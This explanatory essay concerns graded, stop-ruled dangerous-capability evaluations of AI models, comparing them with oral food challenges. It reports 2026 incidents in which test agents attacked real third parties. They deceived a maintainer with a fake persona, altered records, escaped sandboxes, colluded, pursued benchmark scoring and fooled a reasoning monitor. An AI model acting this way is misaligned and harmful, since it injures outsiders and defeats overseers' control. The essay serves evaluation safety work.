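# Running dangerous-capability evaluations in graded steps with stopping rules

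## How a test of a dangerous capability can cause harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. These tests usually cover breaking into computer networks, helping to make biological or chemical weapons, manipulating people, and the system running copies of itself on machines without permission. Developers, government institutes and independent auditors run them on new models. The results affect whether a developer releases a model, to whom, and how tightly it guards the model's files.

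*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for testing what a model is able to do, and distinguishes these capability tests from alignment tests, which measure how the model tends to use its abilities. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts a capability as dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. A chatbot that can explain uranium enrichment, for example, does not give anyone the centrifuges needed to do it.

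The simplest test is a list of exam questions with known answers, and it carries the least risk. In an agent test, evaluators connect the model to tools such as a command line or a web browser, give it a goal (say, extracting a protected file from a practice network) and let it plan and act over many steps. A model set up this way is called an agent. In an uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model's help, another group attempts it without, and evaluators compare the results. Agent tests and uplift studies carry most of the risk because they bring the model into contact with computers and people.

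### Why evaluators remove safeguards

Models sold to the public come with refusal training, which teaches them to turn down harmful requests, and filters (often called classifiers), which block harmful requests or actions as they occur. A test run with these safeguards in place mostly measures the safeguards, which can fail. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, cites a 2025 competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems then in use.

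Evaluators try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They may use a "helpful-only" version, which has no refusal training. They switch off filters, add tools, allow repeated attempts, and wrap the model in a scaffold (software that helps it plan and run code). Sometimes they fine-tune the model, training it further on the task being tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which calls for a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" and the best current scaffolds. Even then, the framework treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

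The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its tests in much the same way. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI switched off the developers' filters in its cyber tests and left internet access on because a capable human attacker would have it too. The report describes such settings as common practice among evaluators.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, explains why a test is riskier than ordinary use. Developers build the controls for ordinary use around abilities that someone has already measured, but evaluators run a test before those measurements exist and deliberately remove some of the controls. The task adds further risk because evaluators usually specify the goal and leave the method open, to see the best the model can do. When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer repairs it before the next attempt. An agent that fails can plan again, write itself a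 new tool, hand part of the work to another agent, or find a route that nobody intended. If the intended route is closed, the real internet becomes useful for reaching the goal another way.

Evaluators work in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the tested system away from everything outside it. An out-of-scope action is one that goes beyond the task and targets the evaluators gave the system. Such an action may be no more than an interesting finding if it stays inside a sound sandbox, but outside the sandbox it can affect a third party, meaning a person or organisation that has no part in the test and has not agreed to it.

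Testing is riskier than release per run, because each test run uses the least understood version of the model with the fewest protections. This doesn't mean testing is riskier overall, since release exposes a model to far more of the world than any test does, and tests have people assigned to watch them.

### Four routes to harm

The examples that follow are invented.

The tested agent may act on real systems or people. Suppose evaluators ask an agent to fetch a file from a server on a practice network, and the server crashes overnight. The agent finds a support password in the server's settings and uses it to sign in, over the internet, to the customer records of the real company that sells the server software. The company does not know about the test. Ending the run stops the agent but, as Lu points out, does not necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or bring back information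 that has already got out.

A test that goes to plan can also leave a hazardous artefact or hazardous knowledge behind. For example, an agent without refusals might examine a copy of the device that controls the pumps in a water plant, find a flaw that the manufacturer does not know about, and write a program that exploits it. The evaluators would then have a working weapon against every plant that uses the device, stored in a log file that forty colleagues can open. Even the result alone can cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues recall a saying about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible, and worry that publishing an evaluation result could spur investment in weapons programmes.

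A test can also harm its participants and staff. Suppose a laboratory pays two hundred volunteers to discuss their health with a model, to measure how well it talks people out of true beliefs. One of them stops taking a heart medicine a week before the letter explaining the study arrives. In a laboratory uplift study, the danger is more physical because a novice may follow the model's bad advice about a reagent. Conversation can also cause serious harm. Singapore AISI counts suicides among the incidents in which chatbots in ordinary use have played a part.

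Finally, the datasets and specially trained models that evaluators make for a test can spread the capability. For example, a team might collect 5,000 fraudulent emails that worked and train a small model on them to see how good it can get, and a contractor might take a copy of the dataset to his next job. Anyone who obtains the dataset can train another model the same way, or skip the training if they obtain the model itself. Shevlane and colleagues also include elicitation techniques, since a prompt or training recipe that brings out a capability for an evaluator will bring it out for a criminal as well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share".

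For trained models, Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between fine-tuning an existing model with off-the-shelf methods and producing a dangerous capability with methods that would themselves merit a publication. They argue that the second is closer to "gain-of-function" research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities in order to study them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, identify a further risk. A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because evaluators working with privileged versions could not misuse it, but this argument fails if someone steals those versions.

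### The warning of 2023

Shevlane and colleagues listed four hazards of testing: the spread of dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure between developers who see each other's results, training that makes models look safe only on the tests, and harm during the test itself. They gave the last one a single short paragraph, noting that evaluations often expose a model to the outside world. Their one real example was the Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4 before its wider release, in which the center used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs.

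Their extreme case, self-proliferation, was hypothetical. They define it as a model breaking out of the environment it runs in, earning money (through crowdwork or ransomware, for example), buying computing power and operating a large number of other AI systems. To test for this realistically, evaluators would have to give the model resources such as accounts, a budget and a network connection. If the model has the ability and the evaluators lose track of it, the test itself causes the disaster. A poorly managed test of this kind, they wrote, "could end in actual proliferation". They also mentioned a more ordinary harm, emotional distress to crowdworkers.

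The paper said little about how to make the tests safe. Groups that run evaluations should establish safety protocols "where necessary", and a table of desirable qualities included "safe to implement". The paper has a graded scheme for *releasing* a model, in which the developer widens the model's exposure to the world only as evidence of its safety builds up, but the main text offers no comparable schedule for the tests. In 2026 part of the warning came true when, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a United Nations brief, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations compromised parts of another company's systems, those of Hugging Face.

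### Realism against safety

A milder test is less likely to cause harm, but a model's failure on one proves little. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a set of test problems that includes buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error that attackers exploit. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of them. Then Project Naptime, run by Google's security research team Project Zero, put a better scaffold around the same model, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones. A success shows that a model can do at least this much, but a failure may show only that the evaluators did not try hard enough, and there is no principled way to tell when they have.

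Another weakness of artificial tests is that some models can recognise them. Singapore AISI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not treat the results of its alignment test of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 as reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. The results of a capability test would be just as unreliable if a model recognised the test and deliberately did badly on it.

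Each of these problems gives evaluators a reason to make the test more realistic, with live internet access, real software, longer runs and real people. But a test realistic enough to settle whether an agent can break into a well-defended company would have the agent try to break into one. Such a test can cause some of the harm it measures, while a test that is too mild cannot settle whether the worst case is possible. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real settings and, after the recent failures of containment, should not, so evaluators should publish the limits of their results along with the scores.

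The dilemma is sharper for some tests than for others. Project Naptime's improvement came from better tooling on the same set of problems and didn't require a live target, so evaluators can add some realism without putting outsiders at risk. Lu proposes nested containment, in which evaluators relax chosen safeguards inside the sandbox while an outer boundary stays in force. The outer boundary can be simple. A rule that blocks the public internet, for example, doesn't depend on knowing how the agent plans to complete its task. Nested containment helps a good deal with agent tests, but much less when the internet or the public is part of what evaluators want to measure.

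If a model succeeds at a task in a mild test, evaluators don't need a riskier test to learn whether it can do that task. They need one only if the mild test leaves the question open, which is the basic argument for testing in steps. But success in a mild test may not show what people could do with the model in practice. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect from mid-2025 models on whether participants completed the multistage work, so the written exercise alone would have given a misleading picture of what novices could do in a laboratory.

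### Terms for a graded test

Driving schools face a small version of the same problem. A car park is a safe place to practise, but it gives the instructor little idea of how a learner will cope on a motorway. A motorway drive would show this, but it would put other drivers at risk. Schools therefore take learners through stages, and this practice illustrates the terms that a graded evaluation needs.

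| Term | Meaning in an evaluation | At the driving school |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion criterion | A condition, fixed in advance, under which evaluators do not admit a test, setting, model or participant | No lessons in a car with worn brakes |
| Step | One stage of the test, with a particular model, safeguards, tools, network access, run length and number of agents | The car park, then quiet streets, then the motorway |
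| Gate | The go or no-go decision between two steps, on criteria written beforehand | Ten clean stops in the car park before the first street |
| Sentinel run | A first run at a new step, with no other run alongside it, which evaluators review before they start any more | One learner drives the new motorway route, and the instructors discuss it before the others go |
| Stopping rule | A condition, fixed in advance, that ends an action, a run, a step or the whole programme | The instructor brakes if the learner misses a red light; two near misses end the day's lessons |
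| Detection delay | The time between a harmful action and the moment someone able to stop it knows of it | A second for the instructor in the next seat; an evening for the parent who later finds the dent |

(CSIS uses "gate" for something else, the point at which a harmful outcome comes within someone's reach.)

A step covers the whole set-up, so changing any part of it makes a new step. Switching on internet access, for example, starts a new step even if the rest of the run is identical. An agent that finds a task too hard may try to get around the limits of the step, so those limits have to withstand such attempts.

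## Evaluations that reached outsiders in 2026

In at least seven cases that came to light in 2026, an AI agent under test acted on people or computers outside the test. All of them happened during cybersecurity evaluations. AISI ran the test in one case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four more cases, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed one each.

The agents reached the internet in three ways. AISI had connected its agents on purpose (chosen access). Anthropic and Meta mistakenly believed that their agents had no connection (mistaken access). OpenAI had cut its agents off, but the agents found a way out (broken isolation).

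The cases need different remedies because a different decision went wrong in each. AISI's agents never tried to break out of their sandbox, so a stronger one would not have helped. Anthropic thought its tests had no internet access, so a debate about whether access was worth the risk would not have helped there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction between a connection left open by a misconfiguration and one that evaluators granted deliberately.

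### AISI's test of 25 to 28 July

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that resemble those of a real organisation. The exercise that went wrong was a routine comparison of a new range with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 runs in all. Each run was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent has to find a protected piece of data (the flag) on the network. The agents worked inside virtual machines that separated them from the rest of AISI's systems.

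As usual in AISI's cyber tests, the developers' classifiers were off, and the agents had open internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. AISI already used finer controls on network access in all its other kinds of evaluation. It also didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed that instruction.

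Most runs went as planned, but in ten runs AISI later counted 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the models. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI's report does not establish that the two models ran under matching conditions, so the counts can't be converted into comparable rates.

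The agent that took most of the actions spent 34 hours on its main attempt. After failing to reach the flag by the intended route, it searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. A coincidence of names led it to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent incorrectly reasoned that malicious code placed in this project would eventually reach a machine inside the practice network. The project's maintainers had no connection to AISI or the test.

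The agent researched the maintainers and submitted malicious code for them to accept. When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, altered the record of what it had submitted, and used a second invented person to vouch for the code. The maintainer still refused it. According to The Hacker News, accepting the code would have compromised anyone developing the project and later anyone who downloaded the finished program. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the run then ended because the agent's time was up. So no one seems to have decided that this run, the worst of the exercise, had gone too far.

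The agent also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, directly to people, and planted instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might pick them up. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol put a malicious server online and broke into a GitHub account that another AI agent had created. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used these. AISI had set up the runs as independent tests, but the agents could leave things for each other on the open internet.

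On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious submission. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also disabled its staff's access to the most capable models.

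The one-hour response was fast, but the out-of-scope actions had begun on 25 July, so detection took up to three days. It also depended partly on luck. AISI had general monitoring of its network but nothing built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The agent was noticed because it used an anonymity network, which is unusual traffic for a research institute. The same actions over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

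AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects on real systems in contained circumstances. It takes little credit for this, writing that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and failed because people were vigilant. One member of the public, for example, suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment built for the purpose. No technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent from succeeding.

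### AISI's own account of the causes

In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt misled the agent into treating the challenge as unsolvable within its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and transgressive solutions. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside the intended scope.

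The behaviour lasted so long because there was no live monitoring, but this does not explain why it started. A monitor designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the actions as they happened, and AISI said afterwards that it would build one.

The most instructive cause is an old decision by AISI, which had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models. That judgment may well have been right at the time, since a model that can't carry a plan through 34 hours of setbacks can do much less with a connection. But AISI kept the setting as models improved and could do more with the same access, and it admits that it did not revisit the judgment quickly enough.

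### Whether a warning would have stopped the agent

In August AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed in a fictional scenario. The answer affects how evaluators can stop an agent. If it has mistaken a real person for part of the exercise, correcting the mistake might be enough, but evaluators need another method if it carries on after the correction.

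AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of this on 23 October. In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos 5 again in a simulation of the evaluation. According to the Indian Express, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, but the attack rate did not fall.

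Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. In its written reasoning, it frequently concluded on invalid grounds that the targets were simulated. According to The Indian Express, it never produced a faulty argument that they were real. If the model had only been confused, one would expect at least a few mistakes in that direction. AISI describes the pattern as motivated reasoning, meaning that the reasoning leans towards whatever conclusion lets the model continue its task.

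This experiment is hard to interpret because the people in the replication were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even where its reasons were bad. AISI accepts that models may act differently when they have information suggesting that they are in a simulation or a test. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems the right policy for anyone planning a test, because Mythos 5 used the same kind of reasoning in July, when the maintainer was real.

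Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine Mythos 5 runs that affected real people and organisations. In its main experiment, Anthropic repeatedly restarted the model from a particular point in the original transcript to see what it would do. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. Once the original run had reached that point, the attack was therefore likely.

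Infobae's 13% figure comes from a different comparison, between replays of Mythos 5. When Anthropic's researchers edited the model's notes before the attack began, to warn it explicitly that its actions could harm real people, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the model treated its own progress notes as proof that its approach was valid, and later signs of harm no longer changed what it did.

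Timing may explain why Anthropic saw a fall from 83% to 13% while AISI found that the truth about the target made no difference. AISI's summary described what the agent had already done, so its corrections may have reached the model when it was already following its plan, and Anthropic's warnings also failed at that stage. Wording may also have contributed, since AISI stated who the target was, while Anthropic's early warning spelled out the possible harm. In both studies, the most important result for running a test is that evaluators can't rely on telling an agent the facts to stop it halfway. Telling it at the start may work much better, but AISI had not done so in July.

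XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. If awareness was the reason, their lower rates of unsanctioned behaviour are weak evidence of how they would behave on the real internet. AISI also saw the same behaviour from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a range of similar scenarios. In introducing its study, AISI (2026) argues that the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, a position that holds under either explanation.

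### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity challenges and helps AI developers run them, supplied the environments in which Claude models reached outsiders in all four of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the design. The agent had to capture a flag in a fictional scenario and could use any method. Anthropic had switched off its usual filters and monitoring but left the models' safety training in place, so these were not helpful-only versions. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected to the internet without either company knowing.

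The prompt's false statement that Claude could not leave the exercise probably did more damage than the open connection alone would have. Practice networks usually contain realistic details, so an agent that finds a convincing company website has no strong reason to think it has left the exercise. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks Claude would likely never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope.

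In the most damaging case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke into it. The model took passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning in all four runs that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

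Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The library's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 had not known about, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if this were the real internet. It then concluded again that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

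A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the system was real and had no connection with the challenge, and it stopped. In July Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign. Its September assessment is less encouraging because, when Anthropic replayed the run from various points, the model kept attacking in most of the replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

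### How Anthropic found out

Anthropic found these cases by reviewing its past cyber evaluations after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had reached Hugging Face. The review began on 23 July. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July.

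At first Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, even though the agent had used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a network's owner to notice a break-in and complain.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agents overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic, the model broke into the systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth than the others, but its account suggests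 that at least one agent tried to stop and had no means of doing so.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

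Each of these runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Someone checking the logs every few hours would have had several chances to notice the problem, and Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that could have exposed it sooner. Checking every route to the internet before the tests started would have been simpler.

### Anthropic's change of view

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It said the models had been wrong about their situation, "arguably reasonably", because Anthropic had misinformed them. By September it had largely withdrawn the second claim. It had based that claim on what Claude wrote in its reasoning, and now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that basis alone.

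A series of experiments on the transcripts changed its mind. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of output from the incident without the preceding context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than the agent had been at the time. The model could therefore recognise the evidence in the output. Making the environment look less like a simulation led Mythos 5 to admit a greater chance of harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and attacked significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

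Anthropic also built a simulated challenge that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took similar actions in roughly 30%. The 80% is separate from the 83% from October, which comes from replays of the GitHub incident. Both newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means outside the laboratory.

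The same reasoning can also mislead the people and programs that check it. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the malicious package because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as having no real consequences. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them on it.

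Anthropic's two accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The network connection is therefore the first thing to fix, and evaluators can fix it without settling what Mythos 5 believed. The September findings matter if a connection is left open by mistake again, because they give evaluators little reason to expect that the agent will notice and hold back.

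### Meta and other developers

Meta had a similar case in July, when a third party's error gave its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access during a cybersecurity test. The model exploited a weakness in a real website and altered the site's database. Kumari does not say how or when Meta found out. Meta later promised independent checks that test environments are isolated, and said it would keep the names of real companies out of its scenarios. Keeping real names out would also have helped in the Opus 4.7 case, where the trouble began with a shared name.

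The Indian Express lists Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents in the same months, but does not describe what happened. The number of such tests is unknown. Anthropic found its four cases because it searched for them, and it needed two searches to find them all.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents were meant to work in isolation, but they exploited a previously unknown flaw, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Kumari, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials. The agents also compromised accounts on four other online services, and the whole campaign lasted more than four days,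 according to Thubron.

The OpenAI incident comes closest to the older fear of a system escaping from its laboratory. Anthropic stressed that in its own incidents, by contrast, the models had used a path that was already open. The contrast is fair. A check for open connections would have caught Anthropic's problem, but the same check at OpenAI could have found nothing wrong, because the agents got through a weakness that nobody had listed.

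The incident also differed in scale. METR's independent review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents in OpenAI's test cooperated far more than AISI's, which had found material left by one another on GitHub. A test with many agents needs barriers between the agents as well as around the sandbox, and at OpenAI both kinds failed. A discovery by one agent could then become available to hundreds of others, so it makes little sense to treat the test as 1,200 separate runs.

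Accounts of the motive differ. Thubron writes that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the benchmark they were taking. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. In both accounts, the agents were trying to do well on the test and had worked out that another company's computers held something useful.

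The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) places the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out. Until then, Hugging Face could secure its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. OpenAI's detection delay was about nine days from the start of the attack.

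### Detection across the incidents

Among the organisations whose first warning is publicly known, none learned of its incident from somebody watching the test. AISI got an alert from its general network security, Anthropic heard OpenAI's news, and OpenAI's victim was able to notice the intrusion. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact either could not detect intrusions or failed to detect these, and the break-ins stayed hidden for much longer.

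AISI's agents began to act out of scope on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure and two days after Anthropic had halted its own cyber tests. Anthropic did not publish its findings until 30 July, so AISI may not have known about them, but it could have known about the Hugging Face incident. Perhaps that incident seemed to have little bearing on AISI's test, since it involved agents breaking out of a closed environment and AISI's test was open by design. But it also showed what agents might do once they were on the internet, where AISI's agents already were.

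Most of these facts come from the organisations whose tests went wrong. METR's review of the Hugging Face incident is an exception, and Anthropic has since given METR wide access to its staff and transcripts for an independent investigation. Each delay in the table is the time from the earliest known out-of-scope action to when the organisation running or commissioning the test learned of it. The delays are approximate where the published dates are approximate.

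| Incident | Access intended | Access actual | First signal | Detection delay | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen access** | | | | | |
| AISI, July | Open internet, mainly for downloading tools | As intended | Alert from general network security | Up to 3 days | No real-world harm; limited effects in contained circumstances |
| **Mistaken access** | | | | | |
| Anthropic with Irregular, three cases from April onwards | None | Open internet | Anthropic's search of old transcripts, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months for the earliest case | User data taken and records deleted at one company; malicious package run on 15 systems, with a break-in at a security company; a third company's application compromised |
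| Anthropic with Irregular, January | None | Open internet | Transcripts that staff assembled for METR in August | About 7 months | Break-ins at third parties |
| Meta, July | None | Open internet | Not stated | Not stated | A real website's database altered |
| **Broken isolation** | | | | | |
| OpenAI, July | None | Open internet, through an unknown flaw | Hugging Face's disclosure | About 9 days | Internal datasets and credentials accessed at Hugging Face; accounts compromised on four other services |

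## How medicine raises a risky exposure in steps

In most of the 2026 incidents, nobody who could stop the agents knew what they were doing until days or months later. Doctors who have to give people something that may injure them try to avoid similar delays in noticing harm by starting with a small amount, watching for a set time and checking the person before giving more. Allergists do this to find out whether a patient is allergic to a food, and cancer researchers do it to find out how much of a new drug patients can tolerate. Researchers giving a drug to humans for the first time often also treat one volunteer before the rest.

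### The oral food challenge

In an oral food challenge, a patient eats increasing amounts of a food under medical supervision to see whether it causes an allergic reaction. The main danger is anaphylaxis, a severe reaction that can obstruct breathing, make blood pressure collapse and occasionally kill. Allergists have safer tests, such as pricking the skin with an extract of the food or measuring blood levels of IgE, the antibody involved in these allergies. But Venter, Halken and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing IgE-mediated food allergy*, explain that these tests only show that the immune system has become sensitised to the food, and some people with a positive result eat it without trouble. Allergists use a challenge when the patient's history and the safer tests leave the diagnosis in doubt.

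Bird, Leonard and colleagues wrote *Conducting an Oral Food Challenge* (2020) for the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology. It gives detailed advice on whom to test. The Academy stops treating such reports as current policy after five years, but Venter and colleagues still draw on this one for much of their practical advice.

Bird and colleagues first consider whether the test result would make any difference to the patient. There is little reason to test someone for a Brazil nut allergy if they are allergic to cashews and pistachios but probably not to Brazil nuts. Manufacturers often process these nuts together, so the patient will probably keep avoiding Brazil nuts even after a reassuring result. A vegan with several allergies and few sources of protein has more to gain from being able to eat another nut.

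Allergists postpone the challenge if the patient has a fever, another illness, a cough or a wheeze, or has needed a quick-acting inhaler for such symptoms in the past 48 hours. Poorly controlled asthma, unstable heart disease and pregnancy are also reasons to wait. Some of these conditions make a severe reaction more likely or more dangerous, and others make the result hard to interpret. For example, if a patient arrives with a cough, coughing during the challenge is weak evidence of a reaction.

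Medicines cause similar problems. Antihistamines can hide a reaction, so patients stop taking them some days before the test if possible. Beta-blockers, prescribed for heart conditions, can prevent epinephrine (adrenaline), the main rescue drug, from working. Bird and colleagues advise against testing anyone who can't stop taking beta-blockers unless the likely benefit outweighs the risk. If it does, they want written consent that mentions the possibility of death.

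Whether a patient is safe to test depends on how much harm a reaction could do, as well as how likely it is. Bird and colleagues compare two children who might take an egg challenge. One has cystic fibrosis, or asthma with poor lung function, and a 10% chance of reacting. The other is healthy, has had only a mild reaction before, and has an 80% chance. They consider the test riskier overall for the first child, because a reaction could do that child much more harm.

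### Doses, waiting times and signs to stop

The usual European schedule comes from PRACTALL, a consensus of the American and European allergy academies, which they updated in 2024. Venter and colleagues give its seven doses as 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 milligrams of the food's protein. Each dose is roughly three times the one before, and together they total 4.443 grams. For cow's milk, the first dose is about a tenth of a millilitre and the last is about 91 millilitres.

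Clinicians in the United States more often divide a normal serving for the patient's age into four or six growing portions. With six, the portions are 1%, 4%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35% of the serving. Bird and colleagues want at least six portions for a patient who has reacted severely before or is likely to react, but accept three or four when the risk is low. They report that starting with a few milligrams seems to lead to fewer severe reactions, while a high first dose may lead to more.

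Clinicians usually wait 20 to 30 minutes between doses, so the full PRACTALL schedule takes two to three hours before the final observation period. The wait is a compromise, because immediate reactions usually appear within two hours of eating, and a patient may swallow the next dose before reacting to the last one. Small dose increases limit the harm when this happens. Venter and colleagues list the best interval among the open research questions.

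Under PRACTALL, clinicians continue if they see no symptoms, pause and reassess if they see a possible reaction, and stop if they see a definite one. An itchy mouth on its own counts as mild. Any wheeze is severe, and so are three or more hives, unless the hives are around the mouth or come from touching the food. The stopping criteria include one severe symptom, or two moderate ones from different organ systems.

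The middle category exists because many symptoms are ambiguous. A frightened child may have a stomach ache and a racing heart without an allergy. In such cases, clinicians can wait longer, repeat the same dose, or end the test and try again another day. Bird and colleagues say that complaints such as nausea or an itchy throat may count as a reaction if they follow three doses or last about 40 minutes.

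Stopping the doses doesn't remove the food the patient has already swallowed, so the clinic also has to be ready to treat a reaction. Before the first dose of food, staff calculate how much epinephrine the patient would need for their weight, and keep it at hand along with oxygen and other emergency supplies. If anaphylaxis begins, they inject epinephrine into the thigh, and repeat it every three to five minutes if necessary. Bird and colleagues list late use of epinephrine among the factors associated with fatal and near-fatal food reactions.

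### How often patients react, and what "tolerated" means

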